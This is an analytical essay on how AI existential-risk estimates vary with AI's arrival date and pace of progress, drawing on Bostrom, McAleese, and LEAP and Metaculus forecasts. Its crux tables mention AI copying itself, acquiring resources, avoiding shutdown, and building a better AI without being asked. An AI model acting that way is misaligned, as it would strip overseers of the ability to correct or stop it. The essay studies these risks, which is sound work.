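A later arrival could be worse, mainly because computers would keep improving in the meantime. This could leave a "hardware overhang", a stock of cheap, powerful computers that developers could use for advanced AI as soon as they learn how to build it or a ban ends. Bostrom fears that AI would then advance explosively, in a world that had no chance to adapt to weaker systems. In an extreme case, superintelligence would run on consumer hardware and no government could control it.

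An overhang forms only if hardware gets ahead of what AI developers can do with it. If AI is late because computers are too slow, there will be little spare hardware when it arrives. Developers can also use spare computing power for safety research. In Gan's scenario, a developer's computing power quadruples in a year. If the developer spends that year only on safety, it can then follow its original path at the original speed with 12.5% of its computing power, instead of the 50% it would have needed a year earlier, and put the rest into more safety research. This works only if the developer chooses to hold back, and a rival with the same chips could use all of them to go faster.

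The speed of progress after arrival matters because people need time to notice problems and fix them. If scarce computing power limits early systems, they may improve gradually, and an early start might then be safer than a late, sudden one. In Gan's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of 18 months for development at full speed, AI speeds up its own development so much that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. But slow progress also means running each dangerous system for longer. An early arrival may not be gradual anyway, since the project that made the 18-month estimate also expects the Automated Coder soon.

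An overhang would also change who builds the AI. McAleese expects more organisations to be able to afford superintelligence as hardware gets cheaper. He would rather have a few large developers, since they are easier for regulators to watch and can pay for safety teams. But he acknowledges that if large developers buy hardware quickly to stay ahead of small ones, AI will arrive sooner, leaving less time to work on alignment.

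A small number of developers can still race each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes them as stuck in a collective action problem and cites Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because it would go ahead without him. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. A careful leader with a lead that short cannot slow down for long. The size of the lead probably matters more than the number of developers, and it could be larger or smaller later.

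### The other risks: McAleese's model

While humanity waits for AI that could protect it, other threats could still end civilisation. McAleese compares the two sides with a few numbers.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if superintelligence had arrived in 2022 | 50% | McAleese's guess, somewhere between 10% and 90% |
| Yearly fall in that risk from alignment research | 1 percentage point | McAleese's guess, which implies solving alignment in about 50 years |
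| State risks, such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids | 0.003% a year | Toby Ord's estimates in his book *The Precipice* |
| Step risks from other technologies, such as engineered pandemics | About 8% a century | Ord's estimates of 1 in 30, 1 in 30 and 1 in 50, combined |

McAleese calls his two numbers very uncertain. He also guesses that the risk falls in a roughly straight line, although diminishing returns would make it fall quickly at first and then slowly. Ord's numbers are also one expert's judgements.

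A year's delay would lower the risk from AI by 1 point. If state risks were the only other danger, it would raise the other risks by 0.003 points, about 300 times less. The step risks are much larger. Spread evenly over the century, their 8% comes to about 0.08 points a year, which brings the total increase from a year's delay to about 0.083 points. The reduction in AI risk is still much larger, so delay would lower the overall risk.

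Delay no longer has a clear advantage if alignment research lowers AI risk by only 0.1 points a year, because each year of delay also raises the other risks by 0.083 points. McAleese says that an estimate within one order of magnitude of the truth is good enough for this comparison. That is true for comparing AI with state risks, but once the step risks are included, an error of that size makes a clear answer marginal.

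However, subtracting one risk from the other slightly overstates the expected loss from waiting. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of destroying humanity's future, an earlier pandemic that destroys that future eliminates only a 50% chance of survival. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) accounts for this. According to Bostrom's summary of the result, it is best to go ahead when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk.

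With McAleese's figures, waiting a year raises the chance of surviving superintelligence from 50% to 51%, a proportional gain of 2%, but adds a 0.083% risk from other causes. If the risk from superintelligence falls more slowly, by 0.1 percentage points a year, the chance of survival rises from 50% to 50.1%. That gain of 0.2% is still more than twice the added risk. Waiting breaks even if the risk from superintelligence falls by about 0.04 points a year. The next table shows the effect of a 20-year delay, during which the other risks add up to about 1.7%. Without the delay, the total risk is 50%.

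| Yearly fall in AI risk | AI risk after 20 years | Total risk with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 30% | 31.2% |
| 0.1 points | 48% | 48.9% |
| 0.01 points | 49.8% | 50.6% |

McAleese concludes that speeding up AI might reduce total risk if the step risks from other technologies are higher than the risk from AI. But how fast the risk from AI is falling matters more here than its size. If that risk starts at 50% and falls by 1 percentage point a year, the other risks would have to exceed 2% a year, which compounds to more than 80% over a century, for waiting to increase total risk.

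The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that step risks are spread evenly over time. Several dangerous technologies could arrive in the same decade, and it might then be better to have superintelligence first to help with the rest. McAleese replies that hurrying AI to change the order leaves less time for alignment. He would prefer to slow the other technologies as well, so that AI could arrive later without increasing the danger from them.

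Some people think the background risks are higher than Ord does. *Superintelligence* treats the state risks before AI, which build up over time, as low compared with the risk of the transition to AI. In *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on the book, Kenzi Amodei raises as a counterargument the "Great Filter", the idea that something stops nearly all life from spreading visibly through space and might still lie ahead of us. Economists give another reason for speed. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) examines the claim that humanity is passing through a "time of perils". Bostrom describes Aschenbrenner's earlier argument that richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth could shorten the dangerous period and improve the odds of long-run survival even while raising near-term risk.

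### Bostrom's timing for people alive today

McAleese wanted to minimise existential risk, whereas Bostrom, in a 2026 paper, asks when superintelligence should arrive if the only aim is to benefit people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because without it everyone alive today will die, most within decades.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everybody dies at once. If the only choice is to launch immediately or never, launching gives people more expected years as long as the chance of extinction is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

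Bostrom then lets the risk fall while people wait. If p is the initial risk, s is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), the best waiting time is:

t = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, launching immediately is best. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, s is 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. Bostrom gives the best waits for many other combinations of starting risk and rate of decline, including these.

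| Yearly reduction in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current value | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best only when the initial risk is high and safety work is fairly slow. If the work is very fast, it is finished before a long wait is needed, and if it is extremely slow, people die waiting for little benefit. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best wait falls to 6.7 years. Adding a typical aversion to gambling with one's lifespan raises it to 8.4.

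Putting McAleese's numbers into Bostrom's model reverses McAleese's answer. With a 50% risk that falls by 1 point a year, launching immediately gives people alive today an average of 700 more years of life, while waiting ten years gives them about 663. Waiting one year improves the odds of a good launch by 2% (from 50% to 51%), but about 2.5% of the people counted in Bostrom's model die during that year. When the aim is to protect humanity's whole future, their deaths don't count as an existential loss, and the loss from waiting a year is only 0.083%.

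In a more detailed version of the model, Bostrom separates the time until developers are able to deploy superintelligence from any pause before they deploy it. He expects a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the real system and use it to help with the work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some, it makes sense to speed up the earlier stage so that this burst of progress starts sooner. The plan depends on somebody being able to stop at the right moment, and Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

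The main objection is that the model leaves out future people. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström points out that Bostrom's earlier work helped make their welfare central to the study of existential risk. He also thinks that most people would reject the gambles in the tables if asked, and that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk. He accuses Bostrom of using the narrow assumptions to protect himself from criticism, since Bostrom can disown the conclusion while others use it to justify rapid development.

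Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised further problems with *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit argued that even people alive today want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as their children's survival. Another reader said that, by the same reasoning, every past generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Others said that Bostrom ignores outcomes worse than death, or that he should have given a probability to anti-ageing medicine arriving without superintelligence. He does model a steep fall in death rates and finds that it lengthens the best pause, but usually only slightly unless people discount the future very little.

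Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider this ethical view the whole truth. He thinks it deserves a vote in a "moral parliament", in which several theories share influence over a decision, and he believes governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But the comparison with McAleese's numbers supports the critics' point that the assumption matters, because counting future people changes the best plan from launching immediately to waiting for decades, even with the same forecasts.

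Bostrom's reasons for speed do not make an early arrival safer. A reader could accept all of them and still think that existential risk falls as people wait, as it does in every row of the table above. In his LessWrong post of the paper, Bostrom says he had planned a second analysis, of the timing that would minimise existential risk, but set it aside because of length.

### Learning that AI is late and making it late

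A late arrival is evidence about what kind of world the forecaster is in, so the difference between r(2030) and r(2040) on their risk curve doesn't measure the effect of a ten-year delay alone.

Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, it arrives in 2030 and carries a 40% existential risk, because it improves too fast for anyone to control. If it is hard, it arrives in 2040, improves slowly and carries a 10% risk. A forecaster's estimate of the risk is therefore 40% if AI arrives in 2030 and 10% if it arrives in 2040. But if AI is easy to build and a treaty delays it until 2040, it may still improve too fast to control, and the risk may still be 40%. The forecaster should be relieved to learn that AI will arrive in 2040, but delaying it until then might not reduce the risk.

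The curve can also hide a real benefit of delay. In a 2022 comment on Lifland's forecasting thread, Kokotajlo said that his overall estimate of the risk would be below 50% if he shared Cotra's timelines, yet his estimate for AGI arriving in 2042 was higher than he had expected. His own timelines were much shorter, so he would be surprised if AGI took until 2042, and he gave some of the probability to "weird" explanations. One was a frightening AI accident in 2025, followed by a ban that held for 15 years, until North Korea built AGI. He thought such a world would be more dangerous than the ordinary late arrival that Cotra expected, because AI would be cheaper to make, there would be more spare hardware, and progress after arrival would be faster.

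Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk is 30% if AGI arrives in 2042 because it was hard to build, and 70% if it arrives then because a ban collapsed. The first always expected a late arrival and thinks that, if AGI comes in 2042, there is a 90% chance that difficulty was the reason. Her estimate of the risk, given arrival in 2042, is 90% × 30% + 10% × 70%, or 34%. The second expected AGI by 2030 and thinks there is only a 40% chance that difficulty was the reason, so his estimate is 54%. They differ by 20 points even though they agree about how dangerous each scenario would be, and neither estimate measures how much delaying AGI would change the risk.

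The effect of a delay also depends on what causes it, so delays of the same length could leave quite different risks. Bostrom compares a leading developer that uses its lead to take extra precautions, a moratorium by one government, and an international ban. The developer's pause needs no new enforcement authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government's moratorium might exempt the military and so move the work there. An international ban could last longest, but it might drive development into secret programmes or become permanent.

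When Lifland filled in his table, he mostly considered what extra time would make possible, while Kokotajlo considered what he could infer about the world from a late date. Both wrote down a probability of catastrophe for a given date, and the numbers alone don't show which question each was answering.

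## Risk estimates made conditional on the date or pace of progress

When Lifland posted his table in September 2022, he knew of no survey that had asked how the risk from AI varies with its arrival date. Only a few groups have answered such a question since. The largest, the LEAP panel, estimated the risk for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030 rather than for different arrival dates.

### Slow and rapid progress

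For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP panellists estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Besides its 339 experts, the panel began with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, though not all of them answer every survey.

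Panellists gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. The institute's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. This table summarises the version from LEAP's first survey, in 2025.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | AI reviews literature as well as a capable PhD student, but people make nearly all the breakthroughs | AI runs laboratories with human assistants and makes rapid but not revolutionary advances | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
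| Freelance programming | AI can do about half of the jobs that take a person eight hours | AI can do almost all jobs that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Robots do this in any American home, as well as most people | Robots do this in any home in the world, fix the plumbing too, and are faster than most people |

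The scenarios describe what AI could do cheaply and reliably, even if laws or habits stopped people from using it. Respondents had to treat each scenario as the best match for the world, not an exact description. Slow progress therefore includes a complete standstill, and rapid progress includes AI far beyond anything in the table.

People disagree even about how close AI is to the slow scenario, the lowest on this scale. One critic gave AI much less than a 0.1% chance of reaching it by 2030, while one of the researchers replied that some people thought AI already had. Judging by METR's time horizons, AI is probably past it by now, at least in programming.

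The median expert gave these probabilities for the catastrophe:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. The increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold, but less than one percentage point. Even with rapid progress, nine tenths of the risk comes after 2030 and half after 2050. This fits poorly with McAleese's view that the danger lies in a single transition, unless the experts think that AI that outperforms the best people in 2030 would still be decades from superintelligence.

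The gap in the 2100 estimates also needs explaining, because slow progress until 2030 leaves another 70 years for highly capable AI to arrive. Experts may think that a slow start makes AGI less likely to arrive this century. But if it lowered the chance from 100% to 60%, and AGI were equally dangerous whenever it came, the risk would fall only from 10% to 6%. The 60% figure seems low enough for the slow scenario, since the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave 80% with no scenario specified. To get down to 2%, experts must also think that a later arrival is safer, or that much of the danger would come after 2100 and so fall outside the estimate.

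In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

LEAP also has forecasts for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. Both groups also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

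On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order did not count as a restriction under the survey question because both models had already been released. An expert who estimates the risk under rapid progress should already have allowed for the response she expects from governments, whatever form it takes, so the 10% is not the risk if nobody acts.

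Panellists also estimated the risk of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put this risk at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two thirds of it to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Some panellists gave AI a high share because they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe in which AI played no part. Those who gave it a low share thought the main dangers from other sources were substantial on their own.

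The risk from causes other than AI appears to be about the same in the slow and rapid worlds. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total in the slow world, the total is nearly 7%, which leaves about 5 points for other causes. In the rapid world, other causes also account for about 5 points (15 minus 10). Medians cannot be combined exactly, but experts don't seem to expect faster AI progress to do much to protect people from other catastrophes. If so, the argument that AI should arrive early because it would provide this protection is much weaker.

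The absolute numbers are less trustworthy than the comparison between them, because people's estimates of very small probabilities depend heavily on the answer format. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning. LEAP's panellists estimated the slow and rapid risks in the same format, so the ratio between the two may be more reliable than a single figure such as 0.08%.

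### From scenarios to an overall risk

An overall estimate also needs a probability for each scenario and an estimate of the risk under moderate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) can supply the probabilities. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave moderate progress an average of 47% and rapid progress 14%, which leaves 39% for slow progress. The remainder for slow progress was 38% among AI experts and 45% among superforecasters.

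If m is the risk by 2100 under moderate progress, the economists' probabilities give an overall risk of:

39% × 2% + 47% × m + 14% × 10% = 2.2% + 0.47m

The moderate figure presumably lies between 2% and 10%. The table shows the overall risk for three values of m, first with the economists' probabilities and then with those of the superforecaster in the same survey who was most confident of rapid progress.

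| Probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress | m = 2% | m = 5% | m = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average economist: 39%, 47%, 14% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 6.9% |
| Most bullish superforecaster: 3%, 48%, 49% | 5.9% | 7.4% | 9.8% |

Replacing the economists' probabilities with the superforecaster's adds almost three percentage points to the overall risk. Raising m, the risk in the moderate world, from 2% to 10% adds almost four. The risk in the moderate world therefore affects the overall estimate at least as much as the disagreement about pace does, even though the slow and rapid worlds get most of the attention.

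These totals are rough because they combine LEAP's medians with another group's averages, and because the economists answered before most of the AI progress of 2026.

### Predicting what the panel will say

LEAP's first survey does not give probabilities for the scenarios, although its members also provided the risk estimates. It asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress that AI had made. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, but that figure is a predicted share of panellists.

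Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 5% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to say it did. If it doesn't, she expects 10% to say it did, because people judge AI differently. So she should expect an average share of 5% × 80% + 95% × 10%, or 13.5%. Anyone who read this as her probability of rapid progress would overstate it by a factor of 2.7.

The institute scores answers by their squared error, so her best answer is 13.5%. Few people will work that out halfway through a long survey, and at least one superforecaster later said he had given his own probability for the scenario instead.

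Critics raised the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025. The researchers defended the question by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a forecast of the panel's verdict is easier to score than a forecast of progress. They also trusted the panel as a whole more than any one member, who might insist that progress was rapid whatever happened. They thought the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings.

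The corrected report says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. This wording is accurate, but readers cannot tell from it how probable each expert thought the scenario was, so the 23% cannot be used to calculate an overall risk.

The survey of economists only partly avoided the problem by asking for probabilities. Its instructions told respondents to allow for disagreement among experts about any given level of AI, and included the averages from LEAP's first survey, which may have influenced the answers.

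### Risk by arrival period

Metaculus users have estimated how the risk depends on the arrival date in *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022), which opened about three weeks after Lifland's thread and uses almost the same periods. The Metaculus figures in this table come from a November 2025 copy of the page. They look like the community's forecasts, but the page lists them under "My Prediction" without identifying the forecaster.

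| AGI arrives | Metaculus | Lifland in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2029 | 50% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 16% | 50% |
| 2060 to 2099 | 15% | 45% (any time after 2060) |

The Metaculus risk estimate is much more sensitive to the arrival date than Lifland's. It falls by more than two thirds across the table, with nearly all of the fall before 2060, while Lifland's falls by a quarter. Weighting the Metaculus figures by Lifland's probabilities for each period gives an overall risk of about 22%. (For arrival before 2025, to which he gives a 1% chance, this uses the 50% risk that Metaculus showed for that period.) Someone who started from that estimate and became sure that AGI would arrive before 2030 would raise it to 50%. On Lifland's figures, the same change would raise the estimate from 50% to 60%.

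The ratio among LEAP's experts is five to one, even larger than on Metaculus. But the Metaculus question and Lifland's table both assume AGI arrives, whereas LEAP's slow scenario leaves open whether it ever does. The outcomes differ too, since LEAP's experts estimated deaths rather than existential catastrophe.

The Metaculus question closes on 1 January 2125 and resolves the next day, so almost nobody forecasting on it now will live to see a score, and nobody will if the catastrophe is extinction. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so at most one of the forecasts conditional on its arrival date can be tested. The test would be a single yes-or-no outcome, which could not show whether 50% had been a better forecast than 20%. Users have little reason to research or update their answers, apart from their own interest in the question. LEAP's estimates for 2100 have much the same weakness.

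### Faster AI research

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study on what might happen if AI sped up AI research. They questioned ten superforecasters and eight people they called experts, who had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

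The experts gave this a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Both groups then estimated it again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. A good result on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day, would have been much less informative to them, because many already expected AI to master it by 2027.

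The superforecasters' answers also limit the probability they could have given to AI succeeding at the month-long projects. Someone who gave a threefold acceleration an 8% chance overall and an 18% chance after such a success could give the success itself at most a 44% chance (8 divided by 18) without contradicting herself. The experts' answers allow any probability up to 98%. These answers are medians from small groups, so neither limit necessarily applies to any individual. Still, the groups may have disagreed more about whether AI would be able to do the projects than about what success would imply about acceleration.

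The experts and superforecasters disagreed about the consequences. METR and the institute asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

This gap did not close when both groups assumed that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast. They raised their estimates by similar proportions, but the superforecasters had started so low that their estimates rose by very few percentage points. For example, if two people at 18% and 0.5% both double their estimates, the gap between their estimates grows from 17.5 to 35 percentage points.

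Participants' written reasons show that they imagined different scenarios when they read the same condition. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters disagreed about this, and many thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme events anyway. Some of the remaining gap therefore comes from disagreement about what faster research would produce, and a more precise question might have reduced that disagreement.

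METR describes the results as only suggestive. The experts were not a representative sample, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two participants could have changed a median substantially.

### What else differs between the scenarios

LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios differ in other ways that could affect the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 with rapid progress and $46 billion with slow progress. With rapid progress, the median expert also gave about a 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. When no scenario was specified, the median expert expected little change in the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies.

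Some forecast outcomes are better if AI progress is faster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow.

The fivefold difference in risk is between two scenarios that differ in more than speed, so we can't tell from the experts' figures how much of it comes from speed. One expert might fear the rapid scenario because robots could do dangerous physical work, and another because authoritarian governments would control the AI. Slowing AI down by a year might not reduce either danger. As with arrival dates, a law that held AI at the slow level until 2030 might not make the world as safe as naturally slow progress would.

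Nobody has observed either scenario, so the 2% and 10% figures reflect only what experts believe about the effect of fast progress. The experts also answered for both scenarios in the same survey, which may have encouraged them to give two different numbers.

LEAP plans to keep surveying its panellists until 2028, so it could check whether they reason as their answers imply. Suppose a panellist starts with the economists' probabilities and a 5% risk under moderate progress, which gives an overall risk of 4.5%. If two more years of AI progress persuade her that the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress are now 10%, 40% and 50%, her overall estimate should rise to 7.2%. If it stays at 4.5% and she has no other reason for optimism, she probably never based it on the pace of progress.

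## How much disagreement about risk comes from disagreement about dates

Someone who expects highly capable AI in 2030 will often be more worried about it than someone who expects it in 2080. To test whether dates are the cause, we can ask both people to assume the same date. If dates are the cause, their risk estimates should converge. Any remaining difference comes from disagreement about what the AI would do. People who expect AI sooner don't always give higher risk estimates. Good Judgment's superforecasters thought Carlsmith's kind of AI was more likely to be possible by 2070 than he did, yet their estimate of the overall risk was a fifth of his.

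### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) reports the most thorough test so far. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk worked together to find out why.

The researchers chose 11 "sceptics" from the institute's 2022 tournament. They were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and had explained their reasoning well. The researchers found 11 "concerned" participants through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then through a wider search for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists. They expected these people to put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%. Because the researchers picked people for their disagreement,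 the gap between the two groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

Participants debated on a forum and met someone from the other group on a video call every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
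| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The debate itself therefore did even less to bring the groups together than the medians suggest. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the groups still disagree, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

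"Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Both groups thought it would very probably arrive this century. If all the risk comes from powerful AI, dividing each group's final risk by its probability of arrival gives a risk, conditional on arrival, of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. If the groups swapped arrival probabilities, their overall estimates would hardly change.

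That rules out disagreement about *whether* powerful AI arrives by 2100, but not about when. If a sceptic expects it in 2090, only ten years remain in which a catastrophe could count. The last row of the table also shows a 405-year disagreement about a later milestone.

### How to score a crux

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. Most of these questions would have an answer by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each one by how much its answer should narrow the gap between a sceptic's estimate and a concerned participant's.

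Suppose two pairs of forecasters consider whether AI will show some dangerous ability by 2030. In each pair, one person now puts the risk of catastrophe at 16% and the other at 4%.

| | Chance that the ability appears | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, worried | 50% | 31% | 1% | 16% |
| Pair 1, sceptical | 10% | 31% | 1% | 4% |
| Pair 2, worried | 25% | 40% | 8% | 16% |
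| Pair 2, sceptical | 25% | 10% | 2% | 4% |

The first pair disagree only about whether the ability will appear by 2030. Once they find out, they will agree completely, so the question is a perfect crux. The second pair disagree only about what the ability would mean. If it appears, the gap between them grows from 12 points to 30, and if it doesn't, the gap shrinks to 6. The expected gap is still 12 points (25% × 30 + 75% × 6).

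The first pair illustrates a disagreement about dates, and the second a disagreement about danger. If people disagreed about risk mainly because they disagreed about dates, questions about how soon AI will reach a given level of capability should make good cruxes.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. They turned 33 of them into questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast, and the most promising into four questions that people spent about an hour on. The best of these was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

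The researchers ranked all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant by how much the answer to this question should narrow their disagreement. They used the median pair, whom they called Blake and Yael, as an example.

| | Chance of a yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 22.9% |
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 0.20% |

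Blake and Yael are now 22.7 points apart, which is the gap for one middling pair, not the average gap. The geometric mean of their odds gives a combined probability of a yes of about 22%. They would be about 30.3 points apart after a yes and 19.2 after a no, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues give a larger reduction of 1.2 points, or 5.35%, apparently because they measured the percentage on a logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in points.

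Nearly all the expected narrowing comes from Yael becoming less worried if the answer is no. Blake would barely react either way.

The 5% figure doesn't show that dates explain only 5% of the disagreement. It comes from one question, and nobody asked participants how they would react to several surprising events together. The sceptics' initial estimates were also so low that they couldn't expect to move far. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later putting it above 1%. The question also looks ahead only to 2030, while the risk estimates run to 2100.

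### What would close the gap

The participants' conditional estimates are more revealing than the scores because they show what each group would think if it turned out to be wrong about the pace of AI. The table gives the medians. The groups' unconditional estimates at the start of the project were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Chance: concerned, sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
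|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25% | 1% |
| AI writes and deploys a better AI programmer without being asked | 10%, 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43%, 2% | 26% | 0.5% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12%, 5% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | 5%, 3% | 9% | 0.09% |
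| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5%, 5% | 2% | 0.10% |

The first three events would suggest that AI is advancing faster than the sceptics expect. They would raise the sceptics' estimates of the risk two to ten times, but still leave them at 1% or below. Someone who thought the danger was real but distant should react much more strongly to learning that it was close.

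The question about economic growth comes closest to testing disagreement about dates alone. The concerned participants gave probabilities between 15% and 75%, and the sceptics between 0.1% and 11.2%. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would push the groups further apart. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would mean a higher risk, eight a lower one, and four no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that dangerously capable AI was coming, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

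The next two rows support the other side of the argument. A collapse in investment or an enforced pause would probably delay AI, and either would cut the concerned group's estimate by more than half. This suggests that most of the gap in percentage points might disappear if the concerned participants came to expect AI much later. The ratio between the estimates would still be large, since 10% is 200 times 0.05%.

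The share of the disagreement that dates can explain therefore depends on whose dates change and on the scale used to measure the gap. In percentage points, the gap shrinks a lot when the worried group moves towards late arrival, but hardly at all when the sceptics move towards early arrival. Even the larger effect is uncertain, because these were ten-minute forecasts and the events involve more than delay. A six-month pause, for example, would also show that governments can cooperate on AI, which is reassuring in itself.

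The two events that would bring the groups' estimates closest together concern alignment. If someone found a convincing theoretical solution, the concerned participants would lower their estimate to 2%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Among the questions with answers by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, the question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about alignment researchers said it would make no difference to them.

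### A longer horizon

The groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years: human extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
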